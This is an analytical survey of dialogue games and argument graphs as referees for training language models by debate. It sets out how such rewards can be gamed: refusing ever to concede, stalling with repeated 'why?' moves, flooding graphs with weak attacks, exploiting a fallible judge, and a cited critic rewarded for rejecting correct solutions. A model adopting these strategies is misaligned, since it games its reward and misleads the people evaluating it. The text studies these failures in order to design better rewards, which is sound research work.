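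Players in a zero-sum game have little reason to agree on a formula, because once a player can tell who would win with it, one of the two should reject it. They could agree before they know which side they will defend, but if sides are drawn at random, each player's expected reward is zero whatever the formula is, so neither gains by being faithful to the sentence or by misrepresenting it. If one player instead writes the formula and the other picks a side, the writer does best with a formula whose truth is hard to work out. Two copies of one model may also agree only because they misread the sentence in the same way.

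The most promising arrangement lets the opponent challenge a translation, using the kind of question that Liu and colleagues put to the programmer:

1. The fixed translator supplies a formula and a list of what its terms mean.
2. The opponent may propose a rival formula in the same vocabulary.
3. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.
4. A judge decides whether the original sentence would be true in that situation.
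5. If the answer favours the rival formula, the opponent wins the play. If not, the opponent loses it.

In the medal problem, the opponent could propose a formula that represents the place and the event separately. The solver might then produce a situation in which the United States won the most medals in Tokyo at an athletics championship but not at the last Olympics. In that situation the premise as written would be true and DeepSeek-R1's version false, so the challenge should succeed. This rewards the opponent for finding real mistranslations, including some that a round-trip translation check would miss. The judge also has a much narrower question to answer than whether the thesis is true.

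Letting the opponent challenge the translation brings back a judge, and the opponent will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the thesis is true and faithfully translated, the opponent has nothing to lose by challenging the translation. If the judge wrongly upholds one such challenge in ten, the proponent's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8. If the opponent may make ten challenges and the judge's mistakes are independent, it falls to −0.30. The opponent should therefore be allowed only one challenge per play.

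The judge must also be able to answer that the sentence does not settle the matter, in which case the trainer should discard the play. That would often be the correct answer for "sanctions rarely work" when the disputed situation depends on partial concessions. GPT-6 Astra usually failed to give this answer when Feng and colleagues withheld the context.

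## Persuasion dialogues won by concession

A referee can also leave sentences in ordinary language and record only the type of each move, such as a claim, a request for a reason or a concession. Two players can then argue about "the city should close its centre to cars" without anyone translating it into a formula. These games are called persuasion dialogues, and their modern study began with Charles Hamblin's publications of 1970 and 1971. In the simplest ones, a player wins when the other gives up. Language models can already play them, but rewarding wins would mostly teach a model never to give up.

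### Six moves and two commitment stores

Each player has a commitment store, the public record of what that player has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. It need not match the player's beliefs. For example, an accused person may publicly maintain their innocence while knowing they are guilty. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main systems and lists six common moves.

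| Move | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede p | Adds p |
| Why p? | Give a reason, or retract p | None |
| p since q | Ask why q, concede q, or give a counterargument | Adds q, and in some systems also p or "if q, then p" |
| Question whether p | Claim p, claim the opposite, or decline to commit | None |
| Concede p | None | Adds p |
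| Retract p | None | Removes p |

(Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, later added the counterargument as a usual reply to "since".)

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the winner depends only on the players' commitment stores. The proponent wins once both players have the thesis in their stores, and the opponent wins once neither does. A dialogue therefore ends when the opponent concedes the thesis or the proponent retracts it. In other systems a third party decides, as when a court convicts a suspect who still claims to be innocent.

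Prakken's running example is an argument about a car.

| Move | Change to the stores |
|---|---|
| Paul claims that his car is safe | Paul adds "safe" |
| Olga asks why | None |
| Paul gives a reason: it has an airbag | Paul adds "has an airbag" |
| Olga concedes the airbag but claims that the car is not safe | Olga adds "has an airbag" and "not safe" |
| Paul asks why not | None |
| Olga gives a reason: newspapers report airbags expanding without cause | Olga adds "newspapers report this" |
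| Paul concedes that they do, but answers that newspapers are unreliable about technology | Paul adds "newspapers report this" and "newspapers are unreliable" |
| Olga gives another reason: the car has a very high top speed | Olga adds "high top speed" |
| Paul retracts his claim | Paul removes "safe" |

Olga wins at the last move because "safe" is now in neither player's store. But nothing forced Paul to retract it. His store contained no contradiction, and he could have asked why a high top speed makes a car unsafe. If he had refused to retract, he would not have lost, even with the same facts and arguments.

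### Hamblin, Mackenzie, and Walton and Krabbe

Hamblin allowed a player's store to contain contradictions. The player has to withdraw one of the two statements only if the opponent points out the contradiction with the move "Resolve". Otherwise players may retract anything, as often as they like. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, describes this as awkward because nobody can build a case on a premise that the other side may take back at any time.

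Mackenzie's 1979 system makes commitments harder to avoid. Silence counts as consent, so a claim enters both players' commitment stores and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges it. Mackenzie also blocked circular arguments by barring players from using a statement as a reason while their opponent is still challenging it. But Mackenzie gave no rules for winning or ending the game, and Prakken notes that the players may freely exchange unrelated claims. Anyone using the system for training would have to add a win condition.

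The "Resolve" move also makes the rules depend partly on logical form again. Mackenzie's players can demand a resolution when the statements in a store contradict each other through an "immediate consequence", a simple inference such as the one from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) shows that two players who disagree about one of these inferences cannot debate it, because the rules forbid them to withdraw or challenge it. This would seldom matter in an argument about cars, but the referee must also recognize the inferences in ordinary sentences, which is a more practical difficulty.

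Walton and Krabbe's 1995 systems distinguish assertions from concessions. A player must defend an assertion on request but need not defend a concession, which the other player may use as a premise. In their permissive dialogues, players may withdraw many of their commitments, but Krabbe explains that a player who withdraws one reason also loses any other reasons that only worked together with it. A player who rejects the conclusion of an argument must also reject at least one of its premises. Play stops after a fixed number of turns, and if neither player has given up by then, nobody wins.

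Walton and Krabbe's rigorous dialogues resemble Lorenzen's games and test what follows from the players' commitments. A rigorous dialogue can take place inside a permissive one. If one player refuses to concede something that seems to follow from their own commitments, the other may demand a rigorous dialogue about it. If the first player loses that dialogue, they have to concede the point.

All these systems assume that players sometimes concede to a good argument. According to Krabbe, a person who never retracts anything "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant". The rules do not require players to be reasonable in this sense, and rewarding them for winning discourages it.

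### Language models as players

In *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, Snaith and Wells (2024) combined dialogue games, which have rules but don't generate text, with language models, which generate text but lack those rules. Their software library is called PrEFACE. A separate program runs the game and lists the legal moves. For each move, PrEFACE gives a language model an unfinished sentence, such as "We should take climate change seriously because …", and the model completes it. The player then chooses among the completed moves.

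Each sentence has a move type before the model completes it, so nobody has to work out afterwards whether it was a concession. But the template can't guarantee that whatever follows "because" is a reason. Snaith and Wells left checking this to future work and said it was still unclear what the check would involve.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, put the rules of an educational debating game, derived from Mackenzie's, into the prompt of GPT-4 Turbo. In early tests the model sometimes challenged every statement the user made, and the original rules did not deal adequately with conceding. The researchers therefore limited its questions and told it to say "I concede" when it ran out of arguments or the user had persuaded it.

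De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates: 28 between a person and the model with the rules, 10 between a person and ordinary ChatGPT, and 13 between two models with the rules. People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against the model with the rules and in 1 of the 10 against ChatGPT. Only 11% of those who faced the model with the rules said they had changed their position, so many of the concessions were not changes of mind. De Wynter and Yuan connect these concessions with people dropping out of the debate. One participant described the model as "wrong, but won't give up easily".

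The debates were more persuasive to an audience. Fifteen listeners, in three groups of five, heard them read aloud. The group that did not know an AI was involved reported a change of position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew.

To test whether models understood such debates, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four other models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1) label the transcripts. The labels covered whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, how strong the argument was, and who won. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on the winner. No model averaged more than about 0.3 agreement with the annotators. The models tended to label arguments as giving no reasons when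 the annotators saw some. They also chose the second player, which was always a model, as the winner in 62% of debates, while the annotators did so in 37%.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can sustain a convincing debate without understanding it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from labelling scores, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o did better than the average suggests, with an agreement of about 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. Its agreement with the annotators' combined verdict on the winner was 0.49, no lower than the annotators' agreement with one another. Still, a model that misses the reasons in an argument would do a poor job of maintaining commitment stores.

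### PERSUASIO: two rankings of the same debaters

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, applied the concession rule on a larger scale. Their platform, PERSUASIO, referees free-text debates using Prakken's six moves. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model set-ups. Each of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) played in three ways:

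- alone, with the rules in its prompt;
- as a team of prompts, which drafted several sentences for every legal reply and selected the most persuasive;
- as the same team with access to a collection of political arguments.

Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students. All were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. The first speaker opened with a one-sentence claim, and the second had to oppose it. A debater won if their opponent conceded the debater's opening claim or retracted their own. If neither had happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a student was taking part, the debate was a draw.

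A language model labelled every sentence as one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context. The stores were updated using further prompts, such as one on whether the speaker had just conceded the other side's opening claim. On a test set of 60 sentences, ten for each move, all three models chose the right label only about two-thirds of the time. Their most common mistake was to confuse "why" with "question", which matters little for the result because neither move can end a debate. Mistaking a polite remark for a concession could end a debate, and ten examples per move are too few to show how often that happens.

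Robinson and colleagues also measured how persuasive the debaters seemed to other people. For each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters, they took six pairs of four-turn excerpts. Seven people judged each pair of excerpts, which gave 9,702 judgements from 3,234 people. The researchers then used the same statistical method to rank the debaters twice, once from the debate results and once from the crowd's judgements.

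| Debater | Rank by perceived persuasiveness | Rank under the formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with collection | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with collection | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with collection | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |
| Best student under the formal rule | 15 | 1 |

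The nine model set-ups took the first nine places for perceived persuasiveness, but a student came first under the formal rule. Robinson and colleagues write that students took six of the top ten places under that rule, although their table lists only five. They conclude that the models' rhetorical polish does not reliably come with logical strength.

The formal ranking supports this less well than it first appears to. All nine model set-ups are in the top 14, and students hold the bottom eight places. The average formal rank is 8.0 for the models and 13.9 for the students, so the models did better on average under both measures. Only the best students caught up with them. The two rankings order 38% of the pairs differently, while two unrelated rankings would differ on half of the pairs on average.

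The comparison has other weaknesses. The crowd read only four turns at a time, but the formal rule applied to whole debates. Mistral Medium, which did well under the formal rule, never debated a student. Robinson and colleagues also did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

### Who decides that a model has lost?

A larger problem is that each model judges whether it has lost. It labels its own sentences, and a debate between models ends only when one of them judges that it has conceded or retracted the decisive claim. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people also have to recognize their own defeat. They acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others, which would distort the ranking.

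A model could therefore finish high in the formal ranking by arguing well, by refusing to concede, or by failing to notice that it had conceded. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. The instructions also discouraged conceding by ranking "concede" and "retract" as the least persuasive of the six moves, and the teams used that ranking to select their sentences. Among the students, the one who came last for perceived persuasiveness finished tenth under the formal rule. That student may have had good arguments and a dull style, or may have been hard to persuade.

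### What self-play would teach

PERSUASIO's developers did not train any models on its results. If they had, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, conceding would never have raised a model's reward, because a draw scores higher than a loss. Stalling in Lorenzen's games would be rewarded for the same reason.

Suppose each thesis has a right side and a wrong side, and chance assigns the sides. An honest player concedes whenever it is on the wrong side, and a stubborn player never concedes. The learner's expected reward is then:

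| Learner | Against an honest player | Against a stubborn player |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stubborn | +0.5 | 0 |

A stubborn learner does better than an honest one whether its opponent is honest or stubborn. An honest player could still earn some reward by arguing well against another honest player, but training makes the other copy stubborn too. Eventually both models argue about everything until the limit, every game ends in a draw, and learning stops.

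Rewarding a model for not conceding could look like progress for a while, because untrained models often give in too easily. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models challenge the answers of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. When the small model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen ended on the correct answer 53% of the time and Gemma only 25%. When the challenger was right and the small model wrong, the figures were 84% and 93%, which suggests that the models mostly deferred. A reward for not conceding would stop them from abandoning correct answers, but it would also remove the concessions that correct wrong ones.

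A related game creates the same incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model by self-play as both problem-solver and critic, with a weaker model as judge. In one version of the prompt, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions. But they rewarded it according to the share of the judge's votes against the problem-solver, so it earned the most reward by getting every solution rejected, including the correct ones.

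Never conceding is only the simplest strategy. If players choose their own opening claims, the first speaker can choose one that hardly anyone could deny, such as "the health service should treat sick people", and wait for the other side to agree. Asking "why?" is also attractive because it adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store. A player can respond to every reason by asking for another, and the rules alone do not end the exchange. Prakken calls this kind of stalling "filibustering".

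### Could a neutral adjudicator help?

Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing their results with those of an independent adjudicator. How much this would help depends on what the adjudicator does. If it only labels the moves, it would usefully stop a model from overlooking its own concession. Snaith and Wells's method of choosing the type of each move before its wording would achieve much the same. Under either approach, a player could still avoid losing by never conceding.

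The adjudicator could instead decide who ought to have conceded. This would deal with players' refusal to concede, but it would make the adjudicator a judge, whom the players could learn to persuade or mislead. Having a judge also makes concession moves mostly unnecessary. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the prompt forbids the debaters to concede.

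### Forced concession

A rule can also force players to be consistent. Suppose the proponent's thesis is that the city should close its centre to cars. The opponent has conceded that the city should do whatever cuts pollution at a reasonable cost, and that closing the centre would do this. If the opponent still rejects the thesis, the proponent could demand one of Walton and Krabbe's rigorous dialogues. A program can referee that dialogue, as it can Lorenzen's games, and the opponent would lose.

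Formalizing only the few sentences in dispute requires less translation than formalizing the whole debate, but the same translation errors can still occur in those sentences. For example, "traffic fell in the centre" and "traffic rose" contradict each other only if both are about the same streets.

Krabbe would let a player who has lost the rigorous dialogue withdraw the conclusion later if the player also withdraws one of the premises. The opponent could then say that pollution is not so important after all. To prevent endless withdrawals, a trainer could impose a small penalty for each one, say 0.2. But every commitment would then risk a penalty, and the safest strategy would be to concede nothing, assert as little as possible and keep asking for reasons.

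Even a successful forced concession shows only that a player's commitments conflict. A player who consistently maintains that Lyon is the capital of France can do so without ever contradicting itself. A proponent can also win with a false thesis if the opponent has carelessly conceded a false premise.

### Costs for evasion

Walton and Krabbe require a player to respond to every claim or argument in the other player's last turn. A program could enforce this if the players label their moves, for instance by deducting a point for each "why?" that gets neither a reason nor a retraction. But a player could avoid the penalty by giving an empty reason, such as "since experts agree". The program would accept it because it does not examine the content of a reason, which determines whether it counts as an answer.

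Prakken mentions two remedies for endless requests. The players can start with a set of agreed facts that nobody may challenge, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so the player who asked "why?" must argue for the opposite claim. Agreed facts would help mainly in narrow fields, such as building codes. A third party would again have to judge which challenges are reasonable.

A penalty for every turn would at least end the stalemate. If each player loses 0.03 per turn, holding out 40 turns for a draw loses 1.2, so it would be better to concede at once and lose 1. But the penalty is the same for the player who is right and the player who is wrong, so either may give up first. A useful reward has to make conceding better than a draw for the player who is wrong and worse than a draw for the player who is right, but the commitment stores do not show which player is right.

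Abbasloo and Cheng get that information from a reference answer. In their training method, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, decides whether the objection is correct, and then gives a final answer. The reward counts correct answers and correct verdicts on the objection. It subtracts 0.5 if the model gives up a correct answer or keeps a wrong one after a correct objection. They note that penalizing only the first of these mistakes would make the model stable but unlikely to revise its answers. The opposing turn earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to make weak objections.

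The resulting models gave up correct answers less often than versions trained in more conventional ways, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. This is good evidence that training can teach a model when to concede. However, the method only works where a reference answer exists, so it could not be used for the question about cars.

Prakken's 2005 framework drops the requirement that the loser concede. Instead, it computes which player is currently ahead from the pattern of replies.

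## Winners computed from a graph of arguments

A referee that knows which arguments attack which can work out who is ahead without waiting for either player to concede. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard method in 1995. It ignores the content of the arguments and uses only an argument graph, which is a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which.

### Which arguments survive

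Suppose the debate about cars in the city centre has produced three arguments.

- A: The city should close its centre to cars, because that would cut pollution.
- B: The cars would only move to the surrounding streets, so pollution would stay the same.
- C: During a trial closure, traffic in the surrounding streets did not rise.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that Dung's method accepts. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes how to compute it. The set starts empty, and each round adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set.

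1. C enters, because it has no attackers.
2. A enters, because its only attacker is B, and C attacks B.
3. B cannot enter, because nothing in the set attacks C. The computation stops with A and C, so the proponent wins.

Now the opponent adds argument D, that the trial took place in the school holidays, when traffic is light anyway. D attacks C. This time D enters the set first, and B follows because D attacks B's only attacker. A stays out because nothing in the set attacks B, so adding D has reversed the result.

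If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, neither enters the set of accepted arguments. If the main claim is one of the two, the trainer has to decide whether its defender loses or draws.

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a game that corresponds to the grounded extension. The proponent puts forward an argument, each player in turn must defeat the other's last argument, and a player who cannot move loses. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument is in the grounded extension. The players contribute the arguments, but once the graph exists, a program can compute the grounded extension without them.

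### Prakken's rule for who is ahead

Real dialogues also contain questions and concessions. In Prakken's framework, every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. "Why?" attacks a claim, a reason attacks the "why?", and a counterargument attacks an argument. Conceding and retracting are surrenders. An attacking move stands if the other player has surrendered to it or if no attack on it stands, so an unanswered move stands. The proponent is ahead if the opening claim stands. Otherwise, the opponent is ahead.

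In the argument about Paul's car, the lead changes with every attack. Paul leads after claiming that the car is safe, Olga leads after asking why, and Paul leads again after mentioning the airbag. Olga's last argument, about the car's top speed, puts her ahead until Paul answers it, so refusing to retract no longer helps him.

Prakken proved that this rule fits the underlying logic if the dialogue is finite, nobody has surrendered, and the players have made every relevant attack they could build from premises already stated. Under these conditions, the proponent is ahead exactly when the defended arguments justify the main claim according to the grounded extension. An argument is defended if every "why?" about its premises has been answered and nobody has retracted any part of it.

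That last condition is demanding. Suppose the opponent objects that closing the centre would inconvenience many drivers, and the proponent replies that hardly anyone drives there. If that is true, closing the centre would cut very little pollution. An opponent who doesn't notice this is still losing, even though the reply undermines the proponent's main claim.

Even when all the conditions hold, the result depends on premises that the players did not challenge, which may be false. A legal counterargument also has to defeat its target in a chosen logic, so a program can referee the game strictly only if someone has formalized the arguments.

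### A number instead of a yes or no

Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Every argument has a starting weight, which attacks lower and supporting arguments raise. For an argument with attackers but no supporters, the formula is

strength = starting weight × (1 − strength of first attacker) × (1 − strength of second attacker) × …

Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5. C stays at 0.5 because nothing attacks it. B gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and A gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The table shows how A's value changes as the debate grows.

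| Latest argument | Strength of A | Change | Is A in the grounded extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| C | 0.375 | +0.125 | Yes |
| D | 0.3125 | −0.0625 | No |

The two methods can produce different winners. After C, the proponent has answered the only objection and wins under Dung's method, but A is still weaker than at the start. If a strength of at least 0.5 counts as a win, the opponent wins. With these weights, a proponent who only rebuts attacks can never bring A back to 0.5 and has to add supporting arguments as well.

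Supporting arguments create a loophole in QuAD. When an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the strength computed from the attackers alone and the strength computed from the supporters alone. Suppose a single attack has reduced A to 0.25. Adding a supporter with strength 0 gives a supporters-only strength of 0.5, so A rises to the average, 0.375. The proponent gains as much from this supporter as from C. A later version, DF-QuAD, closes the loophole by giving a supporter with strength 0 no effect.

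### Turning the result into a reward

The simplest reward comes at the end of the play. The proponent gets +1 if the main claim is in the grounded extension and −1 if not, and the opponent gets the reverse. With QuAD, the proponent could get 2s − 1, where s is the claim's final strength. This reward is −0.25 after C.

A trainer could also reward each move by the change in A's strength. Playing B would give the opponent a reward of 0.25 and the proponent −0.25. These changes add up to the difference between A's final and starting strength, so the incentive is the same as with a final reward, but the model gets more information about which moves mattered. Each player must lose points when the other side gains them. Otherwise, two copies of a model could both collect points by taking turns damaging and repairing the same claim.

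Under Prakken's rule, a reward given at the end of the game may go to a player just for moving last. Each new attack can change who is winning, and a player can nearly always make another, even if it is only another "why?". If play stops after 40 turns, an opponent with the last turn can win by asking "why?" about an undefended premise, while a proponent with the last turn may win by giving an empty reason. Prakken expected self-interested software to behave like this, and warned that it "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing".

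### Graphs built by language models

Someone has to build the graph for an ordinary debate before a referee can compute the winner. This means finding the arguments in the text, deciding which ones attack or support which, and assigning the weights.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that see only the text of a debate rank its arguments as QuAD does. They used the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a website of pro and con arguments. QuAD ranked the arguments using attacks and supports that people had already marked, with every weight set to 0.5. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. On DebatePedia, their average agreement with QuAD was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 with three worked examples, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means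 the same order. On the play, it was 0.11 and 0.35.

The models did better at finding the links. With the worked examples, they scored 0.71 out of 1 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented links. But when Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the DebatePedia arguments without changing the graph, Llama's agreement with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34, so Llama had relied partly on the arguments' order. These models are about two years old, and newer ones would probably do better.

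More recent models do seem to agree more about links than about whole debates. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six models rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.31 to 0.34. It rose to about 0.62 when each model instead scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a formula turned those scores into a ranking. This is a good reason to ask a model for links rather than a verdict, but the links could still be wrong because all six models can make the same mistake.

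Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, automated the whole process. One model marks the arguments in a text. A second, Qwen2.5 7B, compares each argument with every earlier one and estimates the probabilities that the later argument attacks the earlier one, supports it or is unrelated to it. A link counts if its probability exceeds the other two combined. They tried this on ten debates they wrote themselves, averaging 324 words and about ten arguments each. Of the attacks found this way, 7% targeted an argument by the same speaker, compared with 18% when they asked the model for the links directly. Few speakers attack their own arguments, so most of these are probably errors. Alfano and colleagues did not compare the links with human labels.

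Han and colleagues tested whether a computed result can predict who won a debate. Their six datasets contain 2,186 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an online discussion changed someone's mind, which side gained more support from an audience, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view and rated them. A second model, Perplexity Decider, estimated the answer directly from the transcript, and its estimate became the starting weight of the main claim. DF-QuAD then computed the claim's final strength from that weight and the rated arguments.

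| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers directly | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 77.0% |
| Graph, main claim starts at Decider's estimate | 78.4% |
| Graph, main claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| A language model judges the same graph | 75.1% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier graph method | 64.6% |

The formula did better than a language model given the same graph, weights and estimate, which supports leaving the last step to a program. But the graph added only 1.4 percentage points to Decider's answers, and without Decider's estimate it did worse than Decider alone. When Decider was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The correct answers are also verdicts by judges, audiences and other people, so the test measures how well the method predicts those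 verdicts, not whether the winning side was right.

Han and colleagues used the grounded extension for a different task, checking facts against passages found online. When two passages contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. With ten passages per question, the extension included every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it did not help choose among them.

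### One system trained on the result

None of these four studies trained a model on the computed winner. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) did train a model on a computed strength, though not by self-play. A single model, Qwen3-8B, wrote arguments for and against a claim. The claim started with a strength of 0.5, and DF-QuAD computed its final strength. A final strength of up to 1/3 meant "false", at least 2/3 "true", and anything between "uncertain". The model received a reward of 100 if this verdict matched the known answer, and less the further the strength was from the correct range. For a true claim that ended at 0.5, for example, the reward was 50.

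Training on 1,000 claims helped only slightly. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 59.1% on a test set of 750 claims, and from 40.6% to 42.6% (averaged over the three verdicts) on 1,746 real-world claims. Training a separate model to assign the starting weights helped more. The version that did best on the validation data reached 67.7% and 46.0% on the same two sets, using arguments from the original, untrained model.

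Like Abbasloo and Cheng's training method, this one depends on known answers. A self-play reward would use the computed strength without a known answer to check it against, so any error in the graph would carry over into the reward.

### Is the attack really an attack?

The opponent might respond to the claim that closing the centre would cut pollution by saying that many residents enjoy driving. This is not an objection to the claim, but if the program that builds the graph records it as an attack, the proponent has to answer it or lose.

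*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a model decides whether one statement supports or attacks another. When that model is unsure, two models debate the question and another model judges the debate. This reintroduces a judge that the players could learn to exploit.

### Are the weights right?

One of the debates Sanayei and colleagues used is about whether random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. With every starting weight at 0.5, the main claim ends at 0.492, a narrow loss if 0.5 is the threshold. Raising the starting weight of one supporting argument, which cites a European review of the evidence, to 0.6 would lift the claim to 0.506 and reverse the result.

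Giving every argument the same starting weight is simple, but it makes an invented statistic as strong as a careful study. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies such formulas to online discussions, calls the choice of starting weights critical and underexplored. Alfano and colleagues ask a model for a weight and then adjust it according to how predictable the argument's words are from the preceding text. This spreads the weights out more, but predictable wording is not evidence of a good argument, so a player trained on such weights could learn to write clichés.

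### Does silence mean there is no answer?

An argument that nobody attacks enters the grounded extension at once. This rule is reasonable if the players have a fixed stock of arguments. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) describes dialogues about a formal database that may contain contradictions. The opponent concedes when it has no argument left. Because the database is fixed, a program can check that no further argument exists.

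In an open debate, an unanswered argument may only mean that this opponent didn't think of an answer. If the proponent invents the trial closure in C and the opponent doesn't question it, A wins. Misra and colleagues state that their scores measure only how well an argument withstands the attacks made on it, not its truth or persuasiveness. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same objections. AI safety debate has a harder version of this problem, in which an argument is so complicated that nobody can locate its flaw.

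### Winning by flooding the graph

QuAD multiplies the effects of attacks together, so many weak attacks can weaken an argument as much as one strong attack. The table shows A's strength when the opponent makes several attacks of strength 0.1, first when the proponent ignores them and then when the proponent answers each with a counterargument of strength 0.5.

| Weak attacks | A if all go unanswered | A if the proponent answers all |
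|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.299 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.179 |

Seven unanswered attacks of strength 0.1 do more damage to A than one good objection of strength 0.5, which would leave A at 0.25. The proponent's answers help, but ten answered attacks still reduce A's strength by two-fifths. If every argument starts at 0.5, flooding is even easier, because a weak objection then counts as much as a good one. The proponent can also flood the graph with weak supporters. Formulas that add up attacks instead of multiplying their effects, such as the one in *GRASP*, have a similar weakness.

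Under Dung's method or Prakken's rule, one unanswered attack on the main claim is enough to defeat it, so flooding works by raising more attacks than the proponent can answer. A proponent who adequately answers 95% of attacks has a 60% chance of answering all ten out of ten, but only a 36% chance of answering all twenty out of twenty.

Prakken's framework bars players from giving the same reply to the same move twice, but players can get around this by paraphrasing. A stricter version requires every attack to change who is ahead, and the turn passes as soon as it does. The opponent can no longer make ten attacks in one turn, but can still make them one after another as the proponent answers each. This relevance test depends only on the pattern of replies, and Prakken notes that "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could pass it.

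With QuAD, a trainer could ignore any move that changes A's strength by less than, say, 0.05. The first attack of strength 0.1 on an undefended A would then count, and the second would be ignored because it changes A's strength by only 0.045. But the trainer would also ignore good replies deep in a debate. If the proponent answered D by showing that the trial had continued into term time, A's strength would rise by only 0.031, although under Dung's method that reply would win the debate.

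A limit on the number of arguments is cruder but probably more useful. If the opponent may make only three attacks, three of strength 0.1 leave A at 0.36 and three of strength 0.6 leave it at 0.03, so the opponent does best by looking for strong ones. The limit must also cover length, or players will pack several objections into one argument. The drawbacks are that a player with four good objections has to drop one, and that refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a paragraph.

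## Atomic claims settled by a bet or a jury

The starting weights in an argument graph usually come from a model's opinion or from a default such as 0.5. In the 1970s the mathematical physicist Robin Giles designed a dialogue game that takes its numbers from experiments. It requires only a way to test each atomic claim, and the test may give different results on different trials, whereas Hintikka's game requires a fixed truth value for each claim before play.

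### A euro for every failed claim

A player who asserts an atomic claim pays the other player 1 euro if the claim's experiment fails. A player who asserts the same claim twice makes two bets, each with its own trial. Fermüller and Metcalfe explain in *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic* that the rules for "and", "or" and "if" come from Lorenzen. Under these rules, a player who asserts "if A, then B" must assert B if the other player asserts A. A player who asserts "not A" must pay 1 euro if the other player asserts A.

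A player may challenge each compound claim once or let it pass. There is no formal rule, so the proponent may be the first to assert an atomic claim, at the risk of paying for it. The play ends when only atomic claims are left. If ⟨p⟩ is the probability that the experiment for p fails, the proponent's expected loss is then

(sum of ⟨q⟩ over the proponent's claims) − (sum of ⟨p⟩ over the opponent's claims)

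Suppose p fails with probability 0.2 and q with probability 0.5, and the proponent asserts "if p, then q". The opponent challenges this by asserting p, and the proponent must then assert q. If the experiments for p and q are independent, there are four possible results.

| p | q | Proponent receives | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0 | 0.4 |
| Succeeds | Fails | −1 | 0.4 |
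| Fails | Succeeds | +1 | 0.1 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | 0.1 |

The proponent loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 euros on average. Nobody pays anything if the opponent lets the claim pass, so a good opponent challenges it. If the two probabilities were reversed, the opponent would lose 0.3 euros on average by challenging, so a good opponent would let the claim pass.

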